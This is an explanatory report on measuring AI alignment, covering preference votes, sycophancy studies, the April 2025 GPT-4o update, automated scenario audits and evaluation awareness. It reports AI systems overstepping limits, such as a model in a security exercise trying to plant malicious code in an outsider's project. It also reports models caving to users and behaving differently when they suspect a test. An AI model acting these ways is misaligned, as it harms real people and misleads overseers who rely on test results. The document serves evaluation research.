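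The votes are also informative. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of Arena's comparisons without knowing which models had answered. The students spent three to five minutes on each comparison and checked facts with a search engine. Arena's voters agreed with the students on 73–83% of comparisons, while the students agreed with one another on 79–90%.

### Errors that voters miss

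Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference between those two ranges to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Voters gave GPT-4 Turbo too little credit for being factually correct when comparing it with Llama 2 13B. They preferred it in 81% of the sampled comparisons, while the two students who checked the facts preferred it in 87% and 89%. The difference is larger on the rating scale, where GPT-4 Turbo leads by about 250 points based on the voters' preferences and 330 to 370 based on the students'.

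Those models are old, and Llama 2's errors were often easy to find. Errors in a current model's answers are probably harder to spot without checking, so voters' fairly good judgments in 2024 are only weak evidence that they would judge well now. The problem is serious when models cave, because a user who objects to a correct answer usually believes the objection and is likely to be pleased when the model gives way.

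### Adjusting for style

People, like judge models, can be swayed by length and formatting. A style adjustment tries to separate this effect from the quality of the content by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

gap that the votes reflect = gap in ratings + (effect of length × difference in length) + (effect of formatting × difference in formatting)

The software can estimate the effects and the ratings together because a model's answers vary. If a model wins more often when its answer is the longer one, the fit attributes part of its success to length. Suppose 100 extra words add 25 rating points, and B's answers average 100 words longer than A's. Length would then account for 25 points of B's 35-point lead. The remaining 10 points correspond to winning 51% of the votes, which the team could not distinguish from a tie without many more votes.

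Arena publishes code for a leaderboard of this kind and has tried adjusting for emotional tone, which LMArena introduced as "sentiment control". The same method can adjust for other biases once someone notices them. In 2026 the site began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to adjust for each of these biases.

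However, an adjustment may take away some of the credit for useful content, such as when B's answers are longer because they mention a drug interaction that A's leave out. The effect of style also varies with the task. In August 2025 Arena found that it differed between search and ordinary chat, and returned the search leaderboard to unadjusted ratings while it investigated. Finally, the adjusted rating estimates how people would vote if the answers were equally long, but users will receive answers of different lengths.

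This kind of adjustment also can't remove flattery that lies in what the model tells the user rather than in the answer's length or cheerfulness.

### Advice that people rate highly

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) studied this problem in personal advice. It first measured how often 11 models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. Of the human replies that took a side, 39% approved, and the models' average approval rate was 48 percentage points higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

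Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how such approval affects people. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four disputes and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or criticised it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight turns. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o was instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

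After the live conversations, people who had talked to the approving version rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. But they were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people's belief that they were in the right rose by 43–62% and their willingness to make amends fell by 21–28%. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

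An evaluator who relied on ratings would have chosen the approving version. Adjusting for tone would not have helped, because Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and this had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

The experiments compared approval with criticism rather than with a balanced reply, so the ratings may reflect a dislike of being told off as much as a liking for flattery. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right to feel justified. The imagined disputes avoid that problem because readers had already judged those cases, but they measure only how people say they would act in someone else's place. The experiments show that replies people rate more highly can have worse effects, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

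Alignment includes respecting limits set by other people's interests, and the user's ratings alone can't measure whether a model has done so. When a user asks a model about a quarrel, for example, the other person in the quarrel doesn't get to rate the answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already released a model with this fault after users liked it in a test. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

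In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May, it gave a more specific explanation. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward for answers that drew a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures, so it is unclear how much the thumbs-up reward contributed.

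Before the launch, the model generally did well on the fixed tests, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each new version before release, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not mention sycophancy, and were more concerned about tone and style. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and launched the model, which it later described as the wrong decision.

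The A/B test was a poor check on this update in particular because OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings as part of both the model's training and its evaluation. If users tended to reward agreement, that tendency would have made the model more agreeable and also improved its test results.

OpenAI then committed to blocking a launch over problems in areas such as deception, hallucination or personality, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is people's impressions. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an extra trial phase for some releases in which users could volunteer to give feedback.

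### Whose preferences count

Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and 77% of the early conversations were in English. Such voters may want different things from a model than a nurse or a schoolchild would. The PRISM Alignment Dataset, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues released in 2024, links the ratings of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their backgrounds and to what they said they wanted from a model. Researchers can use it to check whether different groups favour different models.

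Groups can differ in how strict they are without disagreeing about which model is better. Chen and colleagues found that people who began voting on Arena later were harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they joined. Such a difference in strictness would distort approval rates more than rankings. Disagreement about which answer is better is a bigger problem because the result then depends on who votes.

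Suppose the team's voters are half newcomers and half experienced users. Newcomers prefer B's model 70% of the time, and experienced users 40% of the time. B's model wins 55% of the votes overall, which describes neither group. If newcomers made up 80% of the voters, it would win 64% of the votes, and its lead would grow from 35 rating points to 100 although neither model had changed. A developer who trained a model halfway between the two might end up with one that neither group likes.

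Collecting more votes will not resolve a disagreement between groups. If the groups differ over taste, the developer can let users choose. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that one default could not suit 500 million weekly users and promised a choice of personalities. If the groups differ over values, such as how frankly a model should discuss religion or whether it should help with a harsh political attack, someone has to decide which answers are acceptable and defend that decision. A vote can inform the decision, but deciding by majority alone does not protect the minority.

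### When a preference score is fair evidence of alignment

Preferences are most trustworthy when users can soon see whether an answer worked. Someone who asks for a shorter version of an email can tell whether it is shorter and still makes the point, but users often can't tell whether a model is right about who was at fault in a quarrel or whether a tax rule applies to them.

An evaluation team can measure how much seeing the correct answer changes raters' preferences about caving, which is when a model withdraws a correct answer after a user objects. The team could collect 400 pairs of conversations in which one model keeps its correct answer after an objection and the other withdraws it. Half of the raters would see only the conversations, and the other half would also see the reference answer. Suppose the first group prefers the withdrawal in 58% of pairs and the second in 20%. Votes from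 raters who hadn't seen the reference answer would then reward caving, so for these conversations the team should use only votes from raters who had.

When collecting votes, the team should also hide which model wrote each answer and show the answers in random order. The raters and their requests should resemble the product's future users and their requests, and the team should report results for each large group separately. If recipe B was trained with a reward model built from similar votes, the team also needs a measure that played no part in training. For example, it could ask people a week later whether they had acted on the advice and were glad they had.

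Even a well-run vote only ranks the models, so if both flatter their users, the winner may just be the one that flatters better. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that their votes measured helpfulness but not safety. In October 2026 Arena launched a separate Alignment Index, which checks records of agents at work for failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have finished a task. The team likewise keeps its vote separate from its caving rule. B's 55% would be a reason to prefer B if both models had passed that rule, but it can't make up for failing it.

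## Testing aligned behaviour directly

Votes show which answers people like, so evaluators have to test directly whether a model tells unwelcome truths, follows its instructions and respects people outside the conversation. The available tests differ mainly in how much of the model's behaviour the evaluator can see.

| Instrument | What the evaluator observes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | What the model says is right | A model can state a rule and then break it |
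| One-reply test | What the model does in a single answer | Some failures only develop over many steps |
| Scenario audit | What the model does over many steps, with tools | Someone has invented the scenarios, and each run is expensive |

Question sets take the fewest resources to run. ETHICS, for example, tests whether a model understands ordinary moral norms in everyday situations. The invented team could ask both of its models whether an assistant should withdraw a correct answer because a user objects without giving a reason. If both replied "no" 99% of the time, they would score equally well, even though A's model gives in to such objections in 11.25% of conversations and B's in 16.25%.

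Some questions about values have no agreed answer to score against. For these, Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, check whether a model's answers change when they should, a method borrowed from economists who study what people would pay for things nobody sells. They had six models advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner rivers at a given yearly tax. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended "yes" all 600 times, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. When they had asked it for the most a richer household should pay, its typical answers were between $575 and $1,650. The two newest models passed every such test that could be scored, which makes their advice coherent, though it could still be wrong.

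One-reply tests put the model in a situation instead of asking the model about it. RealityTest, a 2026 benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), checks whether systems admit to being AI when asked in the ways real users ask. A false answer on an honesty test may come from ignorance, so TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, will give a higher score to a model that simply knows more. The caving test largely avoids this problem by counting only questions that the model first answered correctly.

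MACHIAVELLI has models play text adventure games and scores how much power they seek and how much harm they do. But the games' writers fixed the options in advance, so a model can't misbehave in a way they didn't think of.

### How an automated audit works

An open-ended scenario needs a setting, tools, documents and people who respond sensibly to whatever the model does. Building all this by hand is slow. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, gives most of the work to language models:

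1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a plain-language description of the situation and the behaviour to look for. The team might write: "Play a customer who disputes a correct refund calculation, and see whether the agent changes the company's records."
2. A language model called the auditor makes a plan, writes the standing instructions for the model under test (the target) and invents tools for it to use.
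3. The auditor sends the first message, and the target replies or calls a tool. The auditor makes up the result of each tool call, so no real record changes.
4. The auditor adapts to what the target does. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach.
5. When the conversation ends, a judge model scores the transcript for qualities such as deception, sycophancy and cooperation with misuse.
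6. Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

The first release of Petri included results for 14 models on 111 seed scenarios. By January 2026 there were 181 seeds, according to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026). Two auditors ran each seed once, which gave 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored every transcript, which gave 1,086 scores. The judges came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, a sensible precaution because judge models may favour their own family. All 1,086 scores come from the same 181 seeds, so an evaluator should group scores by seed when calculating a standard error.

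Reading the transcripts is essential. When Anthropic tested whether models would report wrongdoing by the fictional companies they worked for, some tried to do so even when the "wrongdoing" was putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. This behaviour suggests that the models were partly following the pattern of a familiar story rather than weighing the harm, which a count of reports would not have shown.

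Anthropic used Petri to compare its own models with its competitors', which is an awkward position for a developer. It has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. The current version of Petri runs each default seed for up to 30 turns.

### What the rates mean

A seed usually gives the target an opportunity to misbehave, which real tasks rarely do. Suppose B's model exceeds its instructions in 8% of the team's scenarios, and one real task in 5,000 offers a comparable opportunity. A million tasks would then include 200 opportunities and about 16 incidents. If opportunities were ten times as common, there would be about 160 incidents. The team can get the 8% from the audit, but it would need records of real use to estimate how often these opportunities occur.

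Anthropic advises reading Petri's scores as comparisons between models, because their absolute size depends on the number of seeds that could bring out a behaviour, and that number is "largely arbitrary". Small changes to the scenarios can also change the scores. When Anthropic made the opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because they failed to detect the opportunities.

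Even a comparison between models can depend on the mix of scenarios. Suppose A's model exceeds its instructions in 4% of coding scenarios and 12% of customer-service scenarios, while B's does so in 8% and 6%. With equal numbers of each, A's rate is 8% and B's is 7%, so B looks better. If 80% of real use is coding and the rest is customer service, the weighted rates are 5.6% and 7.6%, and A is better. A ranking is reliable only when one model does better on every important kind of scenario, or when the weights come from real use.

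Some scenario studies document individual cases rather than estimate how often a behaviour occurs. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, presents case studies of leading models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud while working as agents. A single well-documented case shows that a model can behave this way, even if the scenario is unusual.

### When a model acts against its own stated judgement

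In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, internet access, switched off the usual safeguards and asked it to break into a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to slip malicious code into a software project belonging to an uninvolved person, whom it described as part of the simulation. AISI reports that no harm resulted.

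In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then used simulations to compare the model's actions with its statements. They started from a summary of the model's work just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the person was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. Next, they either let the model continue the task with simulated tools or asked it directly about the person and the limits of the exercise. The model had the same information in both cases, so missing facts can't explain a difference between its answers and its actions.

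With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs, or 12% (95% interval 4% to 30%).

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5, frequently continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they answered that it would harm a real person. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

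A direct question also draws attention to something that a model may never consider while it works. When models attacked, they reasoned explicitly about harm only 11–57% of the time, depending on the model, so part of the gap may be inattention. But inattention doesn't explain the bad arguments. Mythos 5 often inferred that the person was simulated because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, which many human developers have. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that let the task continue. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that training which rewards finishing tasks encourages it, but they had no access to the training process. All their evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises.

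Eight models were run through 100 simulated security challenges to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or less, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Opus 5 was both auditor and judge as well as one of the models tested, so a second judge would have been useful.

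The scores of zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 mean different things. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or out of bounds. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly concerned practical obstacles, so it might well attack if the obstacles were smaller. Newer Anthropic models were also more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, which could account for some of their restraint. Even if the runs were independent, zero attacks in 300 runs of Opus 5.5 is compatible with a true rate of up to 1% on such scenarios.

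The team can apply the same method to caving. It takes 160 conversations in which people have confirmed that B's model caved, returns to the point just after the user's objection, and asks the model whether the user has given any reason to change the answer. If the model correctly answers "no" in 130 of them, it could recognise an empty objection in those cases but gave way anyway. Teaching it to recognise empty objections would then do little good, and the team should work on how it responds to them.

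### Does a safety test measure safety or capability?

Tests of behaviour can still measure the wrong thing. A more capable model understands instructions better and makes fewer mistakes, so it may do better on a safety test without anyone having worked on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the word in their title for presenting such gains as progress in safety. They propose a check:

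1. Collect the scores of many models on many capability benchmarks. They used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. Rescale each benchmark so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1.
2. Find the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most. Statisticians call this the first principal component. Here it captured 70.8% of the variation in all the scores. A model's weighted sum is its capability score, which was 4.58 for Llama 3 70B and −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters.
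3. Rank the models by capability score and again by the safety benchmark, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

For the last step they use Spearman's correlation. Without ties, the formula is

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 0.8.

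Ren and colleagues judge whether a correlation is high by comparing it with the average correlation between capability benchmarks, which was 0.675, and they treat anything below 0.4 as low. Capability had a correlation of 0.787 with MT-Bench, in which a judge model scores conversations, and 0.621 with Chatbot Arena's ratings. By this standard, tests of "alignment with human preferences" were hardly distinguishable from tests of capability. The individual figures are imprecise because the sample had 26 models, and the 95% interval around 0.62 runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

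*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarises results in which about half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability, including tests of truthfulness and of resistance to fixed attacks. Tests of bias and of resistance to attacks that adapt to the model had fairly low correlations. For sycophancy the correlation was negative, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

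One reply is that a safety property may truly improve with capability. If better models repeat fewer falsehoods, a truthfulness test that reflects this is working as it should. The high correlation then doesn't discredit the score, but it does make a higher score poor evidence that a developer's safety work achieved anything. Another objection, from a reader of the summary, is that capable models tend to be newer and so may have had more safety training, which would produce a correlation even if capability itself had no effect. In response, adamk agreed that the correlations don't show causes and may change with the choice of models, but defended them as a first guide to which problems will persist as models improve.

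A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, because random scores would also have a correlation near zero with everything.

The figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, so an evaluator should recalculate them before relying on them. The simulated security challenges give some idea of how the pattern can change. Among the three OpenAI models, the more capable ones attacked more often. Anthropic's Mythos 5 also attacked more often than the less capable Opus 4.8, but the Anthropic models that followed Mythos 5 attacked less.

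Suppose the team has caving rates and capability scores for 20 earlier models, and a line fitted to them predicts a rate of 12% for models as capable as A's and B's. A's 11.25% is about what the team should expect, but B's 16.25% is about 4 points above the prediction, so something about recipe B other than its model's capability is probably responsible. If B's model were more capable and the line predicted 16%, B's rate would also be about what the team should expect. But users would still lose as many correct answers, so the team's rule should use the measured rate in either case.

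### What alignment benchmarks leave out

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that most benchmarks test too little of what users encounter. For instance, two medical products could be built on the same model, with one passing the user's question straight to the model and the other making the model ask about allergies and current medicines first. The products will behave differently when someone asks about a drug interaction, but no test of the model alone can show that difference.

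Two outside coders read the documentation of 16 benchmarks to see what existing tests cover, and scored each benchmark on eight dimensions. They gave a 0 if the benchmark did not measure the dimension, a 1 if it measured it partly or incidentally, and a 2 if it measured it explicitly. The coders agreed well (kappa = 0.87).

| Dimension | What a test would check | Benchmarks that scored 2 |
|---|---|---|
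| Specification | Whether the model clarifies a vague request | Rifts |
| Steerability | Whether the user can control how the model reaches its answer | None |
| Verification support | Whether the answer helps the user to check it | None |
| Context retention | Whether the model keeps track of earlier turns | MT-Bench, CURATe, τ-bench, Common Ground |
| Grounding | Whether model and user establish a shared understanding | Rifts, Common Ground |
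| Repair | Who does the work of correcting misunderstandings | Common Ground |
| Personalisation | Whether the model applies what it knows about this user | CURATe |
| Workflow | Whether the test includes realistic policies and lines of authority | τ-bench |

All 16 benchmarks scored 0 for verification support, and all but τ-bench, which scored 1, scored 0 for steerability. This result is weaker than it sounds, because two of the benchmarks test judges or reward models, and two others, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, test knowledge and reasoning, so they wouldn't be expected to measure help for users. Vishwarupe and colleagues also chose the benchmarks themselves and didn't include scenario audits. Still, the well-known tests they examined do have this gap, and it matters for caving, because a user who can check an answer has less reason to make an empty objection.

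They also tested whether a supporting prompt could fill the gap. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout each answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four different standing instructions, which gave 180 transcripts. One set of instructions, the verification prompt, told the model to help users verify its answers. Coders who did not know which instructions the model had received scored the transcripts from 0 to 2. On the 12 questions that left out needed details, the verification prompt raised Claude's average score for verification support from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o scored 0.33 with or without it, and Llama scored lower with it (0.50) than with a plain prompt (1.25).

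Twelve questions per condition is a small sample, and the GPT-4o result is puzzling because GPT-4o follows the verification prompt closely and scores 2 in an example conversation in the same paper, which was not part of the blinded test. The scores also describe the text of the answers, not whether anyone checked them more successfully. The experiment is therefore suggestive at best about these three models, but it is good reason not to assume that a prompt that works on one model will work on another.

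Suppose the team adds a line to its product's instructions telling the model to keep a correct answer unless the user gives a reason to change it. If A's caving rate falls to 6% and B's to 15%, the gap grows from 5 points to 9. If B's falls to 7% instead, the gap is 1 point, and B might pass with enough questions. So the team has to rerun the test on both models whenever it changes the instructions. Scenario audits can also include the real instructions. Anthropic describes an add-on for the third version of Petri that runs the target with the actual product's system prompt and surrounding software.

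### A checklist for the caving test

The same kinds of evidence that bear on any test's validity apply to the team's own.

1. **Convergent evidence.** Do other tests of the same behaviour rank models in a similar order? The team runs its 20 earlier models through an audit in which simulated customers dispute correct figures, and compares the ranking with that from the caving test. It should expect clear agreement here, but not with tests in which the user names a wrong answer, since Huang and Zhang found those rankings almost unrelated.

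2. **Response to what should matter.** Alexander and Kling recommend checking that answers respond to what should change them and ignore what should not. A model should change its answer more often after sound evidence than after an empty objection. If it changes equally often after either, or when the user merely asks again, the caving rate is measuring something other than deference.

3. **Discriminant evidence.** Is the caving rate distinct from general capability and from stubbornness? The team calculates its correlation with the capability score and with the updating test.

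4. **Predictive evidence.** Does the rate forecast what happens in the product? In a limited trial, the team collects 200 real conversations with each model in which a user objected, without a reason, to an answer that experts confirm was right. Suppose A's model withdrew 30 of those answers and B's 42. The rates of 15% and 21% are higher than the test's, so the test understates how often users will see caving. The gap of 6 points is close to the 5 that the test found, but its margin of error is about 7.5 points, so the trial alone can't confirm that there is a gap. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,250 such conversations per model, which means exposing many more users to recipe B before the team knows whether it is acceptable.

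## When a model recognises that it is being tested

Both of the invented team's models caved more often with real users (15% for A's and 21% for B's) than in the caving test. One possible explanation is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. The test will underestimate how often a model caves if the model keeps its answer when it suspects a test but caves when it believes the user is real.

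Evaluation awareness can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose A's model caves in 15% of the conversations it doesn't recognise as tests, B's model caves in 21%, and neither caves when it recognises a test. If both recognise a quarter of the test conversations, their measured rates are 11.25% and 15.75%, and the test still ranks them correctly. But if B's model recognises half of them while A's still recognises a quarter, B's measured rate falls to 10.5%, and its model wrongly appears better than A's.

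Models' awareness of being tested already interferes with real assessments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Such remarks don't settle whether the results are wrong, because a model may mention a test without changing its behaviour. It may also recognise a test and not mention it. Evaluators therefore have to find out separately whether a model can recognise a test, whether it says so, and whether its behaviour changes.

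### How evaluators measure awareness

| Measurement | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a model to classify transcripts | Whether it can tell tests from real use | It may never consider the matter unless asked |
| Read the model's reasoning | Whether it says so | Misses recognition that the model doesn't put into words |
| Probe its internal activity | Whether it can tell, without asking it | May pick up the format of a test rather than its purpose |
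| Give the same task under different framings | Whether its behaviour changes | The framing may change more than the model's belief about being tested |

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) applied the first method to 12 models, using 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Each model was scored by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest.

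The wording of the question can greatly change how often a model labels transcripts as tests. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motive behind an interaction, it labelled at most 5% of the transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work as tests. When they asked about the origin of the same transcripts, it labelled more than 89% that way. They therefore used a separate sample to choose the questions that worked best for each model, up to a maximum of five. Using the same questions for every model could lower a model's AUROC by up to 0.08.

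Heidari and colleagues measured how often models show, unprompted, that they are aware of being tested. They had GPT-5.4 read 3,000 answers from each of six open-weight models to questions from MASK, an honesty test. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of this awareness. They also built a probe, a simple calculation that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity. They recorded each model's activity on 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in activity within the pairs to get a direction, and the probe measured how far the activity on new prompts pointed that way.

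At its best layer, the probe separated tests from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. But its readings hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation was always below 0.19, and in most of the models a random direction predicted this just as well. A low rate of mentioning tests is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't noticed them.

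### Recognising a test or recognising its format

A model can often tell a test from an ordinary conversation by its format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file with a standard name, without any idea of why someone is asking. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how much of models' apparent awareness comes from format. Of 37 open-weight models, 24 classified transcripts better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. The researchers then used 5,733 prompts in which tests and real requests each came in both benchmark format and casual wording. The best AUROC fell to 0.622, and that of Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, barely above chance.

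This is only partly reassuring. If a model behaves more cautiously whenever a prompt is formatted like a benchmark, its benchmark scores will be misleading whether or not it recognises that it is being tested.

Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures of awareness and its effects across models. Only one of the 15 correlations between them was statistically significant. Models that were better at spotting tests tended to be less affected by changes in how a harmful request was framed (a correlation of −0.79). This is the opposite of what an evaluator would expect if they assumed that better detection meant more distorted results.

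Their framing experiment shows how easily an evaluator can misread a change in behaviour. They gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, and on average the models complied with 18.0% of them. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the prompt said that the situation was real. Either remark may simply have made the models more careful, so the first drop alone is weak evidence that they were behaving well for the grader's benefit. In *Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how far models' own values bias their answers, telling models that the prompt was a test of their behaviour greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tried. Without a matching note saying that the situation is real, it is hard to know how much of that reduction came from the mention of a test.

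### Does recognition change behaviour?

Two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions. In one, Aranguri and Bloom, working with the AI company Goodfire and AISI, examined how open-weight models reason on about 19 benchmarks. In roughly 3–6% of answers, the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be being tested, and models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those answers than in the others. They concluded that voiced awareness of testing inflates measured safety. The rate of such remarks nearly doubled between two versions of the Olmo 3 model that differed only in about three weeks of extra reinforcement learning. The training recipe may therefore affect how often a model suspects a test, which matters when comparing recipes.

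Simply comparing answers with and without remarks about being tested can exaggerate the remarks' effect, because blatantly harmful requests may provoke both a remark and a refusal. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff therefore edited the reasoning itself. They tested eight open-weight models on four benchmarks of 500 items each, covering safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. About a third of the way through a model's reasoning, they inserted either a remark about being tested or an unrelated sentence, and let the model continue. The two versions led to almost the same answers. Removing remarks that models had made themselves caused only small shifts, and unedited answers to the same prompts differed by at most 3.7 points.

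The remark had more effect when Knecht and colleagues put it at the start of the reasoning, where it moved political answers 11.3 points towards not taking a side. They suggest that models often settle on an answer early and comment on the test afterwards. Some large shifts don't show in the averages. GPT-OSS-120B's political answers moved 26.1 points to the left, while other models became more noncommittal. On the safety and alignment benchmarks, the models already behaved well most of the time, which left little room for improvement.

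The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If 6% of answers contain a remark and the model refuses 18 percentage points more often in those answers, the remarks can account for only about 1 point of the overall refusal rate. An effect of that size could be real but negligible for most decisions. It would be larger on prompts that arouse more suspicion.

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied the 55 prompts that drew the most remarks about testing from FORTRESS, a set of harmful requests. They collected 500 answers to each from Qwen3-32B, and about a third of the answers mentioned a test. The model refused 34.7% of the time when it didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it mentioned a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it mentioned a test of its safety. The difference between the two kinds of remark remained when they compared answers to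 the same prompts. A benchmark that draws remarks about ability tests might therefore show little effect on refusals, while one that draws remarks about safety tests at the same rate shows a large effect.

Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted remarks of both kinds. Compared with a general remark about testing, one kind raised compliance and the other lowered it, but the paper is inconsistent about which did which. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the kind of suspicion affects compliance than of the direction of each effect.

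Models also differ in how much their remarks about being tested affect their decisions. Aranguri and Bloom found that in Kimi K2.5 the remark itself caused the change in behaviour. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning just before such a remark and let the model continue, it made a similar remark in 66% of cases. The suspicion evidently came from the prompt and the earlier reasoning, so deleting the remark did not remove it.

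These experiments on models' remarks about testing do not rule out that unspoken awareness affects behaviour. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use type hints, a kind of label in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. After they suppressed every detectable remark about testing, one model still used the hints 7.0 points more often in tests, and another 65.3 points more often. Because the models were trained to behave this way, the result shows only that such a gap can persist without detectable remarks, not that ordinary models have one.

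### More realistic scenarios

The obvious remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. AISI tried this for agents that assist with AI research, and checked whether the model suspected a test. According to the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned testing unprompted, but did not often express a firm belief that it was in a safety evaluation. It was more certain when the task was safety research. How often it mentioned testing varied with the details of the scenario in no clear pattern, so it would be hard to predict which detail to change.

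Adding more detail to a scenario may not stop a model from suspecting a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, in scenarios designed to tempt agents into misbehaving, awareness depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the surroundings were. Convincing company emails will not help if the request itself makes no sense. Evaluators should also use more than one measurement to check a revised scenario, since fewer remarks about being tested might mean only that the model has stopped mentioning its suspicion.

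### Changing the model's internal activity

Developers who have access to a model's network can instead try to suppress its awareness during the test. They do this by steering, which changes the network's internal activity by adding or subtracting a direction like the one Heidari and colleagues found. If the model behaves worse when steering makes it less aware, its ordinary test results were probably too favourable. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from voiced awareness, the model sometimes became more likely to misbehave in scenarios built to tempt it. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, also reports that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour.

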